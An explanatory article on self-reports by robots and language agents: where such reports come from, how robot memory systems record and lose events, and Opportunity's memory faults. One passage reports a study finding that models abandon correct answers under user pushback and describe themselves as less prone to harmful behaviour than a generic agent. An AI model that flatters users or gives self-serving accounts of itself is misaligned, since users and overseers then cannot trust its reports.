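# Self-reports of memory and internal state in robots and language agents

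## What an artificial agent reports when it describes itself

A self-report is a statement an agent makes about its own memory, state, actions or reasons. Robots and software agents now make such statements routinely because many of them run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can fluently answer almost any question, including questions about the machine it is part of. How much a listener can learn about the machine from an answer depends on how the answer was produced, which is rarely clear from the wording.

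In an invented example, a household robot tidies a flat while its owner is at work. In the evening the owner asks why its account of the afternoon is so thin, and the robot replies, "I keep a simplified journal when I am saving energy." Real systems do parts of this. The journal is a set of notes that the robot writes about what happened, for its own later use. Saving energy means running in a mode in which the robot senses, computes or records less so that its battery lasts longer.

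The robot might add other remarks about itself, which would make different kinds of claims. "I write less in this mode" describes how the robot is set up. Its truth depends on a rule in the software, so if it is true, it stays true even with the power off. "Nobody came in" is about whether an event happened, and its truth depends on what happened at the front door that afternoon. "My battery is low" describes a present state, so it can be true now and false after an hour on the charger. "I stopped to save power" gives a reason, which is harder to establish because it implies that the robot would have carried on with a full battery. The robot could be right that it stopped and that its battery was low, but wrong that it stopped because of the battery, for example if a chair leg had jammed a wheel.

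In the sentence about the journal, the robot makes a claim only about how it is set up. The owner will probably also infer that the robot was saving energy that afternoon and that this is why its account is thin, but the robot didn't actually say either of these things.

### The parts of a talking robot

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the example of a tokeniser that keeps "beautiful" whole but cuts "Leiden" in two. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

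P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth, so the model produces a true sentence about the journal only if its training or the text before the answer has made that sentence likely.

A language model computes with two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. The weights hold what the model learned in training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The activations arise as the network processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. The context window is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, and van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation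 because the software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the earlier turns along with each new question. When the text outgrows the window, the harness can use compaction, in which the agent writes a handoff summary that replaces most of the text, then continues from it.

A robot also has a body and runs several more programs. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a robot agentic when an agent plans and coordinates the task using its observations and feedback on its actions. To fetch something from a drawer, such an agent might select a skill for opening drawers, check whether the drawer has opened, and then reach in or revise the attempt. Cameras and other sensors supply the observations, perception software turns them into something a planner can use, and a controller converts the chosen step into motor commands. A memory store keeps information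 that may matter later. A speech recogniser turns the owner's question into text, and a synthesiser turns the answer into sound.

The language model receives only what these other programs pass to it. In one system that Qin and colleagues describe, the model gets images and receipts for executed actions, while separate software handles the depth geometry. A language model can also issue movement commands itself. The same survey reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot arm this way, succeeded on average in 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks, more than the trained robot policies in the comparison. But general-purpose models are slow and costly to run, so designers have a reason to leave fast decisions to simpler programs. If a routine in the household robot's controller cuts the motors at 10% charge, the language model's statement "I stopped to save power" describes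 a decision that another program made.

Even a report as simple as "my battery is low" depends on information from outside the language model. A circuit on the battery measures the charge, and software sends out the figure as telemetry (measurements a machine transmits about itself). If the harness copies "11%" into the context window, the model can turn it into a sentence, but it can also produce the sentence without that reading. As Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, robots have instruments for the state of their bodies, such as joint encoders and torque sensors. A language model ordinarily has no counterpart for its own workings, since standard training never shows it its internal states.

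### Four places an answer can come from

A language model could produce the journal sentence from its training text alone, without any information from the robot. The web has many manuals for phones and laptops that reduce background activity when the battery is low, and many stories in which robots explain themselves. For a model trained on such text, a remark about saving energy is a natural answer to a question about an account with little detail. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same possibility for the sentence "I am uncertain about this answer", which may only repeat how people and earlier AI systems express doubt in similar contexts.

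Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how generic such self-descriptions are. They recorded how models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, and then asked the models to predict their own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. When asked in the second person, the models consistently ascribed harmful behaviour to themselves less than to a generic agent. The results show that much of what a model says about itself could come from a general picture of AI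 assistants, but they do not trace any answer to a particular text. They also concern forecasts of behaviour, so they have little bearing on a robot that reads out a battery figure.

Training can also teach a model facts about itself that no text ever stated. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers drew five random preferences for each agent and trained models on 5,000 example choices that followed from these preferences but never spelled them out. When asked how much each attribute counted for them, the models gave answers that correlated with the hidden preferences at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the extra training. But the trained models may have been retrieving a stored fact about their preferences rather than monitoring the decision as it took place.

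The context window is a more mundane source. Developers usually put standing instructions there, which might include "In energy-saving mode, keep journal entries to one line." The robot's sentence is then a paraphrase of its instructions. The owner's question is also in the context window, and a question like "Is that because you were saving energy?" can suggest an answer to the model. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work by Szeider in which models' self-reports changed with the framing of the context while the state of the task stayed the same.

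The robot may also look things up. Besides its journal, it may have a log, which software writes automatically without the language model choosing what goes in. Either can serve as an episodic memory, a searchable store of particular past events. The robot searches, finds thirty lines for the morning and two for the afternoon, sees low battery readings beside those two, and infers the rule.

*Learning to Live* (2026) describes a trial on an A3 Ultra robot in an office building. The developers turned 24 hours of video from October 2026 into a timestamped memory. The agent answered questions from those records and went back to the images when it needed to.

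When an agent answers from a record, faults in the record carry over into the answer. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a case from ReMEmbR, a system that stores captions of a robot's camera footage with the time and position. Someone asked for a soda machine, and the robot drove to a water fountain, which a caption had labelled a "silver machine". Captions like these fall between a log and a journal, because software determines when to write them and a model chooses the words. The first-person notes in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) are closer to the household robot's journal. While a robot is on its way, its note mentions a red radio on the coffee table. Once the robot arrives, the note shrinks to "I moved to the radio", with no mention of the coffee table. The note gets shorter because the task has progressed, not because of the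 battery.

A language model can also draw on its own activations when it describes itself. Every answer is computed from activations, but a report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helps produce it, and the model isn't guessing from training text or visible behaviour. For example, a model writing a journal entry would be introspecting if the pattern of activations that keeps the entry short also led it to say that it is writing briefly. It could not report last Tuesday's entries or the battery's charge this way unless some text or signal had brought that information into its activations. Evidence that models can introspect at all is recent and patchy. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the best models tested detected a concept planted in their activations about 20% of the time, under favourable settings.

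### Accuracy and grounding

Suppose the journal sentence is true and could have come from any of the four sources. The manufacturer then sends an update that makes the robot keep a full journal in energy-saving mode as well, and the owner asks again the next evening. If the sentence came from training text, the robot repeats it, although it is now false. If it came from the standing instructions, the answer changes only if the update also rewrote that line. If the robot infers the rule from its records, it will correct itself once it has enough longer entries, but may describe the old rule until then. If the report depends on the activations during writing, it would change with the first long entry but describe only that entry.

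A report is accurate if it matches the facts. It is grounded if it would change when the thing it describes changed. Lindsey illustrates the difference with a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model. A transformer is the usual type of neural network for such models. The model may give this answer because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. If they had trained a different kind of network to give the same answer, the answer would be wrong.

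A report can also track the state it describes and still be wrong. A battery gauge that always reads ten points too high rises and falls with the charge but is never correct. This fault may be better for an owner than an ungrounded sentence, because a constant error is easy to correct once found, whereas the owner has no sign of when an ungrounded sentence stops being true.

A report can be grounded without introspection. A household robot's "my battery is low" is grounded if it follows the telemetry, even though anyone with a cable could read the same figure. Researchers disagree about how much more introspection requires. Comsa and Shanahan, as *Don't Ask* summarises them, require a causal connection between the state and the report. Song and colleagues, whose criterion *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* sets out, require the agent's own route to be more reliable than observation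 by a third party or to take less effort. They therefore require privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own state that an outside observer with the same evidence and effort could not match. Correct answers alone do not establish either a causal connection or privileged access, so *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for evidence in the mechanism that produces the report. Grounding is often enough for a household robot, since an owner who wants to know the battery level does not need the robot to have privileged access to it.

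### People who misreport their own reasons

Psychologists studied unreliable self-reports in people long before machines could produce them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their responses often consult a theory of what would plausibly cause such a response. Such a self-report is accurate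 when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Inaccurate ones are usually called confabulations, meaning plausible accounts given without access to the relevant facts and without intent to deceive.

The paper drew strong objections, including that people do have access to some of the causes of their behaviour and that the useful question is under what conditions. Its authors had already conceded that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report such causes accurately, for example if someone interrupted them in the middle of a choice. The paper's warning that a plausible explanation may be wrong still holds. A low battery is a good reason for a robot to stop, so a language model will readily produce "I stopped to save power" whether the battery or the chair leg stopped the robot.

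## How a robot's memory is written and turned into an account

Suppose a chair leg did jam the household robot's wheel at ten past two, and the owner asks in the evening why the robot stopped. To answer from memory, the robot's software has to detect the jam, describe it in words, store the description, retrieve it hours later and use it to write a reply. An error can occur at any of these steps, and the reply will sound fluent whether or not one does.

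### From sensor readings to a sentence

A robot's cameras and joint sensors produce a constant stream of images and numbers, most of which nobody will ever ask about. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the memory software of the ARMAR humanoid robots in Karlsruhe, which is inspired by psychological models of human memory. In these models, a sensory store holds raw input just long enough to pass it on, and input that gets no attention is lost. A robot needs some rule to select what to keep, as attention does in these models. For example, its software might start a new event whenever an object changes place, the robot begins another action or somebody speaks. If a wheel jams and none of these things happens, the software includes the jam in the "driving to the kitchen" event instead of recording it separately.

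A template or a model then describes the event. It can pick the wrong word, as when a caption called a water fountain a "silver machine", or leave out a detail that matters later. The software may store the description under the wrong time, merge it with neighbouring entries or delete it to save space. In the evening, a search may return a different stop, perhaps one from four o'clock, when the battery really was low. Finally, the language model writes the reply. If it receives one entry recording that the robot stopped and another recording a battery level of 14%, it may join them with "because", although neither entry gives a cause.

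Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a system in 2022 that writes a robot's diary, to make people like the robot more. One of them took Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, for a walk around the campus, chatted with it, played with toys and "fed" it by touching a sensor on its arm with tagged food. As Ichikura, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automatic Diary Generation System including Information on Joint Experiences*, software recorded each event along with a photograph. It later captioned the photographs, grouped similar captions and kept one photograph from each group. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, turned the descriptions into a first-person diary.

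Some lines in the diaries have less evidence behind them than a reader might assume. One is "I succeeded in fetching the toy." The software counted a game as a success if its object recogniser gave the toy a probability above 0.7, which measures recognition rather than fetching. Another is "I was even more happy." The emotion labels came from a program that sorted the researcher's chat messages into categories, so this line depends on what she typed rather than on any state of the robot. For a game that the software had marked as failed, the paper quotes the line "played with my favorite Pokemon ball".

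Of 192 people who compared two versions of the robot's diary, 157 preferred the one that mentioned the games and conversations over one written from photo captions alone. But the questionnaires covered only impressions of the robot and the diary, and the study did not score either version for accuracy. A memory system that people will rely on for facts needs to be tested for accuracy.

### A tree with raw data at the bottom

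Earlier programs that described a robot's past either applied hand-written rules to log files or needed training on large sets of recordings, and they covered a few minutes at a time. In *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024) aimed to cover months using existing models. Their system arranges the robot's record as a tree.

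The lowest level of the memory holds the raw data for each moment: images, sound, joint positions, the robot's location, its current action and goal, and any words it spoke. The next level holds a scene graph for each moment, which lists the objects in view and how they relate, such as a cup on a table. The software groups moments into events according to changes in the scene graph, the action or the goal, or new speech, and describes each event by filling in a template. It then groups the events by the goal they served. A language model processes the list of goals in order, groups neighbouring goals that belong together and summarises each group. It then groups and summarises its own summaries in the same way until one covers the robot's whole history.

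The lower levels are therefore mostly a log, while the summaries at the top are closer to a journal.

When someone asks a question, the tree starts closed, so the model sees only the top summary and the period it covers. The model then issues short commands to open a branch, search below it for entries with a similar meaning, or close an irrelevant branch. Most of the tree stays closed, which keeps the amount of text small. If no description contains the answer, the model can have a second model look at the stored images. If it reaches the limit on the number of rounds, the software makes it answer from whatever is open, so the answer could easily be a guess.

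Bärmann and colleagues tested the system on simulated household chores that averaged about six minutes. They joined up to 100 of these episodes into histories spanning up to nearly two simulated months. They also recorded 3.3 hours of activity by a real humanoid robot, ARMAR-7, over two months and wrote 30 questions about it. A language model graded the answers about the simulated chores, and its grades matched human ones in 88% of a sample. The researchers graded the ARMAR-7 answers by hand.

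| What the tree was built from | Fully correct | At least partly correct | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 simulated episodes, exact actions and objects | 48% | 74% | 8,500 |
| 100 simulated episodes, exact actions and objects | 34% | 62% | 10,400 |
| 100 simulated episodes, images and speech | 19% | 51% | 13,300 |
| 100 simulated episodes, images only | 15% | 35% | 11,900 |
| ARMAR-7's own recordings | 43% | 70% | 12,800 |

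Even with exact records from the simulator, the system answered at most about half of the questions fully correctly. Accuracy fell much further when software had to infer the robot's actions from images, probably because the action recogniser was right only 62% of the time. With five episodes and only images, a model that received the images directly answered 24% of questions fully correctly, compared with 9% for the system that used the tree. Without the tree, the model cannot open the wrong branch or rely on an incorrect description from an earlier step.

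The tree does better on long histories. With 50 episodes and exact records, a model that read the whole text history at once got 24% fully correct and needed more than a million tokens. The tree got 32% fully correct with under 5,000 tokens. At 100 episodes, the full text no longer fitted into the context window.

The researchers also traced the causes of the wrong and partly wrong answers. In one version of the ARMAR-7 test there were 20 of these. The search contributed to 19 and faults in building the tree to seven, as some answers had more than one cause. In one case, the model was asked about the last time the robot had grasped the milk but looked at an earlier occasion instead. Some summaries, such as "performed various actions", were too vague to guide a search.

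The household robot's account can therefore omit an event that its record contains. The lower levels of the record may include the jam, with the correct time and a picture of the chair, under a summary that reads "tidied the flat". A model searching for why the robot stopped is unlikely to open that branch if the one beside it mentions a low battery.

### Notes that the agent rewrites

The tree keeps its raw data, so a better search could still find the chair. A robot that relies on its own notes may have nothing underneath them. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built a memory of this kind for robots that clean kitchens and fetch ingredients, tasks that take up to 15 minutes. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, split the robot's control between two policies, which are programs that choose what to do next. The low-level policy moves the arms and receives recent video,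 up to 54 seconds of it in the experiments. The high-level policy picks the next subtask and keeps a short text note of progress:

π(lₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁ | oₜ, mₜ, g)

Here g is the task, oₜ the current observation and mₜ the current note. From these, the high-level policy produces the next instruction, lₜ₊₁, and a new note, mₜ₊₁. It receives no earlier observations, so it has information from ten minutes ago only if every rewrite of the note since then has kept it. If one version drops the colour of a bowl, later versions can recover it only if the bowl comes into view again.

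The notes drop such details by design. To make training examples, the researchers gave a language model the list of subtasks from a recording, each marked as failed or successful, and asked it to keep only what still mattered for the rest of the task. The note for three bowls of different colours thus reads "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet". The notes also leave out failed attempts. If the robot misses a bowl twice and then picks it up, the note stays the same until the third attempt, then records the success.

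Leaving out the failures makes the robot work better. It did significantly worse when the researchers replaced these notes with a plain list of all past instructions. Its training data came mostly from people who had demonstrated each step once, without mistakes, so a list with "pick up bowl" three times in a row was unlike anything it had learned from. But leaving out failures can also make a note a poor basis for telling someone how the task went. An owner who asks whether the robot had trouble with the bowls couldn't find out from this note. The experiments measured only how well the robot did its tasks, since nobody designed the notes to answer an owner's questions.

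A robot could keep both a complete log and a journal. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, do this with ordinary files and folders. The harness automatically saves what the agent observed, what it did and the outcome at every step, and adds a line to a searchable index for each episode. The agent writes separate files with its findings, general advice, reusable procedures and current plan. It revises these files as it learns more, while the log stays unchanged. The notes cite the episodes they draw on, which makes them easier to check later.

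Su and colleagues tested this in the video game Minecraft. In one run, the agent recorded a sheep on a hillside and planned to go back for food. It then enlarged the stored image, found that the animal was a wolf, corrected the note and looked for food elsewhere. If it had stored only the words, it would have had to walk back to discover the mistake.

The stored images and the periodic revision of notes both contributed to the results. On the hardest Minecraft task, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra reached 16 of 24 milestones, compared with 12.7 for the best rival memory system and 6.3 without lasting memory. It reached 9.7 without the stored images and 9.0 without the revision of notes. These figures are averages of only three runs each, and they measure progress in the game, not how often the notes were wrong. Neither Minecraft nor the circuit-design program used in the other test has the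 blurred images or slipping wheels that a robot has to deal with.

An automatic log can also lead to errors. In the circuit-design test, an agent had to change a power supply from 9 to 5 volts. The editing command returned "OK", and this went into the log. In a run with one of the rival memory systems, the agent accepted the "OK", although the drawing still showed 9 volts. The agent with the filesystem memory checked the finished circuit and got it right. The log was correct that the command had returned "OK", much as Spot's record was correct about the recogniser's confidence, but neither entry proved that the job was done.

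### Words, pictures and positions

The example of the sheep that was a wolf suggests that a robot should store images as well as descriptions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, tested this with MeMoREval, a benchmark of 53 tasks in four simulated buildings. A simulated robot first goes through a fixed series of events, such as seeing someone put a mug in a cabinet. Later it has to answer a question about the mug or fetch it. It gets no new observations then and has to submit its whole plan in advance, so it can't make up for gaps in its memory by opening every cabinet.

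In the main comparison, every version had the same recorded observations, agent and basic text record. The researchers varied only what they stored alongside the text: nothing, written descriptions of the camera images, the images themselves, or the images with scene graphs that gave the position of each object. They repeated this with five ways of organising the memory. The table shows the averages for the main model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A task counts as solved only if the agent gets every request in it right.

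| Stored alongside the text record | Tasks solved | Cost of writing, per 1,000 steps | Cost of reading, per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | $9.30 | $0.031 |
| Descriptions of up to 64 tokens | 56% | $11.08 | $0.038 |
| Descriptions of up to 1,024 tokens | 60% | $12.09 | $0.030 |
| Images | 70% | $9.30 | $0.026 |
| Images and object positions | 75% | $9.30 | $0.028 |

Without any memory, the agent solved 3 of the 53 tasks. When the researchers gave it the relevant facts in writing, it solved all of them, so text is enough if it contains the right facts. But whoever writes a description has to choose the details before anyone has asked a question. Making the descriptions 16 times longer raised success by only four percentage points. The images helped most where the robot had to tell similar objects apart by colour or pattern, raising success from 55% with the longest descriptions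 to 73%. Object positions helped with questions about layout, such as what had stood to the left of a book, but not with counting things across rooms.

Images were also cheaper to write than descriptions, because saving a file requires no call to a language model. However, the costs in the table cover only model use, not disk space or the energy needed to run the camera, which matter more to a robot on a battery.

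Some of these differences depend on the set-up. The basic text record left out colour and texture by design, so its 39% is a low estimate of what text can do, and the longer descriptions are the fairer comparison. The object positions were exact because they came from the simulator. In two successful demonstrations on a real robot, the researchers labelled the objects on its map by hand. The advantage of images also varied with the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55% of the tasks with images and 39% with the longest descriptions, but the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash did slightly better with descriptions, at 45% against 41%. Combining images and positions worked best for all three models.

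Wang and colleagues also let a language model decide which images to keep, using only the text record and without seeing the images. It kept between 8% and 55% of them, depending on how the memory was organised, and the success rate fell in every case. The rate dropped from 63% to 46% with a memory laid out like a small wiki, where the model kept 8% of the images. A robot that keeps a selective journal faces the same problem, because it has to choose what to record before it knows what its owner will ask.

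In a memory that worked as a running transcript, success with images fell from 68% to 28% when the researchers joined ten or eleven tasks into one history. The software had saved every image, but the oldest text had dropped out of the part that the agent could read. That text included the step numbers that the agent needed to request the images from those steps.

### A robot that reviews its day

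A robot can also use its memory to set its own goals, as in *PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The system runs on a wheeled, four-legged robot with an arm, which travels between the floors of an office building by lift and stairs. After each action, the software records the command, the robot's state before and after, whether the action succeeded, how much time and energy it took, and the surroundings. It condenses these entries into a summary of the day.

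Once a day, a large language model on a remote server compares the day's events with a three-sentence description of the robot's personality, such as lazy, playful or cautious. It writes goals for the next day and adjusts the rewards that steer the robot's choice of actions. After the playful robot's battery nearly ran out several times, its minimum charge for exploring rose from 35% to 40%.

The researchers tested the daily review in a simulator because long trials on the real robot would have been expensive and risky. All five personalities ran out of battery on the first day, but by the third day they all lasted the full 24 hours with at least 72% charge left. Part of the improvement came from doing less. The lazy robot, for example, went from resting 14.5% of the time to 49.8%. When a much smaller model on the robot did all the work, the robot lasted an average of only 2.85 hours on the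 third day. That model also had to choose every action, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a poor review. The researchers then ran the real robot in the office building with the behaviour the simulated robot had reached by its third day.

Liu and colleagues measured how long the robots lasted and how well their behaviour fitted their personalities, but not whether the summaries matched the day's records. An error in a summary would have practical consequences. If the household robot worked this way and its summary wrongly attributed the stop at ten past two to the battery instead of the chair, its goals for the next day might include resting at a higher charge, and the chair would still be in the way.

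## What the record loses when a robot saves energy

Suppose the household robot's account lacks detail because it did spend the afternoon in energy-saving mode. Its software could have checked its sensors less often, recorded only large changes, summarised more coarsely, kept entries in memory that loses its contents without power, or deleted old entries. Each method leaves a different kind of gap, so the owner can't infer much from a missing entry without knowing which one the robot used.

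### Five ways of recording less

A robot that takes a picture every five minutes instead of every ten seconds saves energy because the camera, the object recogniser and the captioning model all run less often. But it misses whatever starts and ends between two pictures, and it can time the events it does record only to within five minutes.

A robot can also keep its sensors running and write an entry only when a reading has changed by more than a set amount. With a threshold of five percentage points, if a battery falls from 34% to 30%, the log still shows 34%. A long gap between entries could mean that nothing changed or that the sensor failed, unless the software adds an occasional entry to confirm that the sensor works. If the software compares each reading with the one just before it instead of the last one recorded, a slow decline never crosses the threshold, and the log could show a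 full battery until the robot shuts down. Recording by threshold reduces writing and later processing, but the sensor uses as much power as before.

A robot can save energy by writing coarser summaries, such as one for the afternoon instead of one per task, or by using a smaller language model to write them. Coarse summaries tend to leave out short events and the order in which things happened. A smaller model may also make more mistakes, which are harder for the owner to notice than gaps because a wrong entry looks like any other.

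The robot can save energy by holding new entries in RAM, the computer's working memory, instead of writing each one to permanent storage immediately. But RAM keeps its contents only while the power is on, so a shutdown erases every entry made since the last save, including important ones.

When software deletes old entries, the record starts out complete and loses entries as they age. The owner might get a good answer at six o'clock and none a week later. Deletion frees storage and can shorten searches, but the robot has already used the energy needed to make the entries.

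Recording less is a minor topic in research on energy-saving robots. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (Gupta, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2020 to 2024. Motors used the most energy in 68.4% of them, and 69.6% tried to save energy by planning better movements. Only 11.4% dealt with switching off idle parts, and only three studies (3.8%) dealt with sending or handling less data. These shares are approximate because GPT-4 did much of the sorting, and people checked only about a tenth of the papers at each automated step.

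Of the five methods, looking less often is the one most clearly used to save power on a real robot. NASA's Mars rover Opportunity powered down every night to conserve energy. It also held data in RAM for long periods, but that was because its permanent storage was faulty. *eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) and *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) describe robot memories that summarise and delete to limit storage and search, not to save power. I found no study that measures a robot's self-reports both in and out of an energy-saving mode. Such a study could easily be missed, because Gupta's review has no category for what a robot records or says about itself.

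### A visitor who stays for a minute

The loss from looking less often is easy to calculate. Suppose the robot looks at the front door every T seconds and a visitor stays in view for L seconds. If the visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point between two looks, the chance that the robot catches the visit is

P(caught) = min(1, L / T)

If the robot looks every T seconds, at least one look falls within any visit that lasts T seconds or longer. The robot catches a shorter visit of L seconds only if the visitor arrives in the last L seconds before a look, which make up L/T of the gap between looks.

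In the full mode, the robot looks every 10 seconds, or 2,880 times over eight hours, and always catches a 60-second visit. The saving mode reduces this to one look every 300 seconds, or 96 over eight hours, so the robot catches only one in five 60-second visits but still catches any visitor who stays five minutes.

The record is therefore biased towards long events. If ten people come for a minute each and ten for five minutes each, the saving-mode record will contain on average two of the short visits and all ten long ones. A summary written from it would suggest that most visitors stay a while. The robot can't correct this from the timings, because if it sees a visitor in one look and an empty hall in the looks before and after, the visit could have lasted anywhere from a moment to just under ten minutes.

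The formula assumes that the robot detects anyone present whenever it looks, and that the timing of visits is unrelated to the robot's schedule. Frequent looks also reduce the effect of recognition errors. In the full mode, the camera takes six images during a one-minute visit. If the recogniser overlooks a person in 30% of images, independently each time, the probability that it misses the visitor in all six is less than 0.1%. In the saving mode, the camera takes at most one image during the visit, and the same error rate lowers the probability of detecting the visitor from 20% to 14%.

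Now suppose the journal has no entry about visitors, and the robot says, "Nobody came in." Before asking, the owner thought it equally likely that someone had come for a minute or that nobody had. Assume that every look works and that the robot never records a visitor who wasn't there. Out of 100 such afternoons, 50 have a visitor. In the saving mode the robot catches 10 of these and misses 40. The 50 quiet afternoons leave a blank journal too, so there are 90 blank journals, and in 40 of those cases someone came:

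P(visit | blank) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%

In the full mode the robot catches all 50 visits, so a blank journal means nobody came. In the saving mode, a blank journal only lowers the owner's estimate of the chance that someone came from 50% to 44%, or from 5% to 4% if the owner started there. "Nobody came in" therefore adds almost nothing to what the owner already believed in the saving mode, however confidently the robot says it.

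An owner who doesn't know the mode can't tell whether the answer is 0% or 44%. Treating both modes as equally likely gives 29%, but that is a guess about the robot's settings. The log should therefore include the mode and the interval between looks as well as the events. Whether the robot can tell its own mode is a separate problem. If it has those settings, it could give a more useful answer, such as "I looked at the door 96 times and saw nobody." The owner can then judge how likely it is that the robot missed someone.

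### Opportunity's nights without flash memory

The solar-powered rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 for a three-month mission and was still driving more than ten years later. It shut down each night to save energy. While its flash memory worked, these shutdowns did not erase the day's data, because the rover could first save the data to flash, which keeps its contents without power.

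In August 2014 the rover's computer restarted a dozen times. According to JPL's *Memory Reformat Planned for Opportunity Mars Rover* (2014), engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, suspected worn-out memory cells. On 4 September they reformatted the flash memory, which clears it and marks bad cells so that the computer avoids them, but the faults continued. The rover also had what the engineers called amnesia events. In Mars Daily's *Mars rover Opportunity suffering from amnesia says NASA*, the project manager, John Callas, explained that when the rover failed to use the flash, it stored its telemetry in RAM and lost the data when it slept.

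The team reformatted the flash again on 4 December. The improvement was brief, according to a NASA status update reproduced in SpaceWar's *Opportunity Flash Memory Resets Continue*. The rover restarted again on 6 and 7 December, and on 8 December the team started it without flash.

From then on, each shutdown erased whatever science data was in RAM. JPL's *Opportunity Working in No-Flash Mode for Now* (2014) explains that the rover therefore sent each Martian day's data towards Earth before it slept. According to Rayl (2015), writing for the Planetary Society, the rover could keep only as much data as it could transmit to an orbiter that same day, and it lost the rest at the next nap or overnight sleep. With flash, as JPL noted in March 2015, it could collect more on a busy day than it could send and transmit the rest over several days.

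The rover's flight software and critical command sequences were in other permanent memory, so it still had its instructions in the morning but had lost any of the previous day's data that it had kept only in RAM. A household robot with the same fault could correctly describe its rule for keeping a journal and still have no record of the previous afternoon.

In March 2015 the team changed the software to avoid one of the seven banks of flash memory, and reformatted the rest. JPL's *Rover Amnesia Event Follows Latest Memory Reformatting* (2015) reports another amnesia event five days later. The rover lost no science data, and the restarts, which had happened several times a day before December, had stopped for the moment. But Callas said nobody clearly understood the cause. *Mars Rover Opportunity Update* (Baalke, 2015), a status report posted from a JPL address, describes another restart and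 amnesia event on 20 May and the team's return to using only RAM on 23 May. The rover was still working this way at the end of the year (Rayl, 2016).

The rover powered down at night both before and after its flash memory failed, but doing so erased data only after the failure. A household robot could likewise be saving energy, as it reports, but be wrong that this is why its account lacks detail, if the real cause is a worn-out memory chip.

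Once the team had chosen to run without flash, they knew that nothing in RAM would last the night and could plan the day's transmissions accordingly. They had no such warning of an amnesia event, in which the software tried to save the data and failed.

Opportunity also had a much deeper energy-saving state. During a dust storm in June 2018, engineers tried to contact the rover and got no reply. JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018) says they assumed its batteries had fallen below 24 volts and the rover had entered "low power fault mode". In that mode everything shuts down except a clock, which periodically wakes the rover to check its power, according to Scientific American's *As Massive Storm Rages on Mars, Opportunity Rover Falls Silent*. The rover could not report the mode while it was shut down, so the engineers inferred it from the silence and what they knew about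 the storm.

### What survives a simulated year

A robot with working storage can still lose detail when software compresses its record. eMEM stores text descriptions of what a robot's sensors picked up, each with a time and a position. When a task ends, a language model summarises the descriptions. A search can find both versions until a maintenance routine drops the text of descriptions that have reached a set age, one hour by default, and leaves only the summary. A separate list of objects, with their positions and the times they were first and last seen, survives the compression.

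Rasheed and Kabtoul tested this in 20 simulated houses. In each one, a robot visited every position it could reach and turned full circle there, while software recorded scene descriptions, detected objects and room labels. The researchers then moved the clock forward by between one hour and one year, with compression along the way, and asked whether particular objects were in the house. Half of the 480 questions were about objects that were there and half were about objects from other houses, so that a model that always answered "yes" would not score full marks.

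Even after a simulated year, the system almost always recognised the objects that had been present. It also wrongly answered "yes" to about 15.5% of the questions about absent objects, whether the delay was short or long. The researchers traced these errors to a few near-synonyms, such as "keys" and "key chain".

A false "yes" matters more when the object is unlikely to be present. If half of the objects asked about are present, as in the test, and the system never misses one, a "yes" is right 87% of the time. If only one in twenty is present and the error rate stays the same, a "yes" is right 25% of the time. The calculation for the front door assumed that the robot never records a visitor who wasn't there, but a real recogniser would sometimes make that mistake.

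The test shows little about memory for brief events, because the objects stayed in place throughout a thorough tour and the system may have answered from its list of objects without needing the summaries. The paper also describes moving a clock forward rather than feeding in a year of new observations. When the researchers had the robot tour a second house a simulated day later and then asked about the first, the score was 69.4 out of 100, compared with 89.1 in the single-house test. The two tests used different questions, so interference from the second house may not explain the whole difference.

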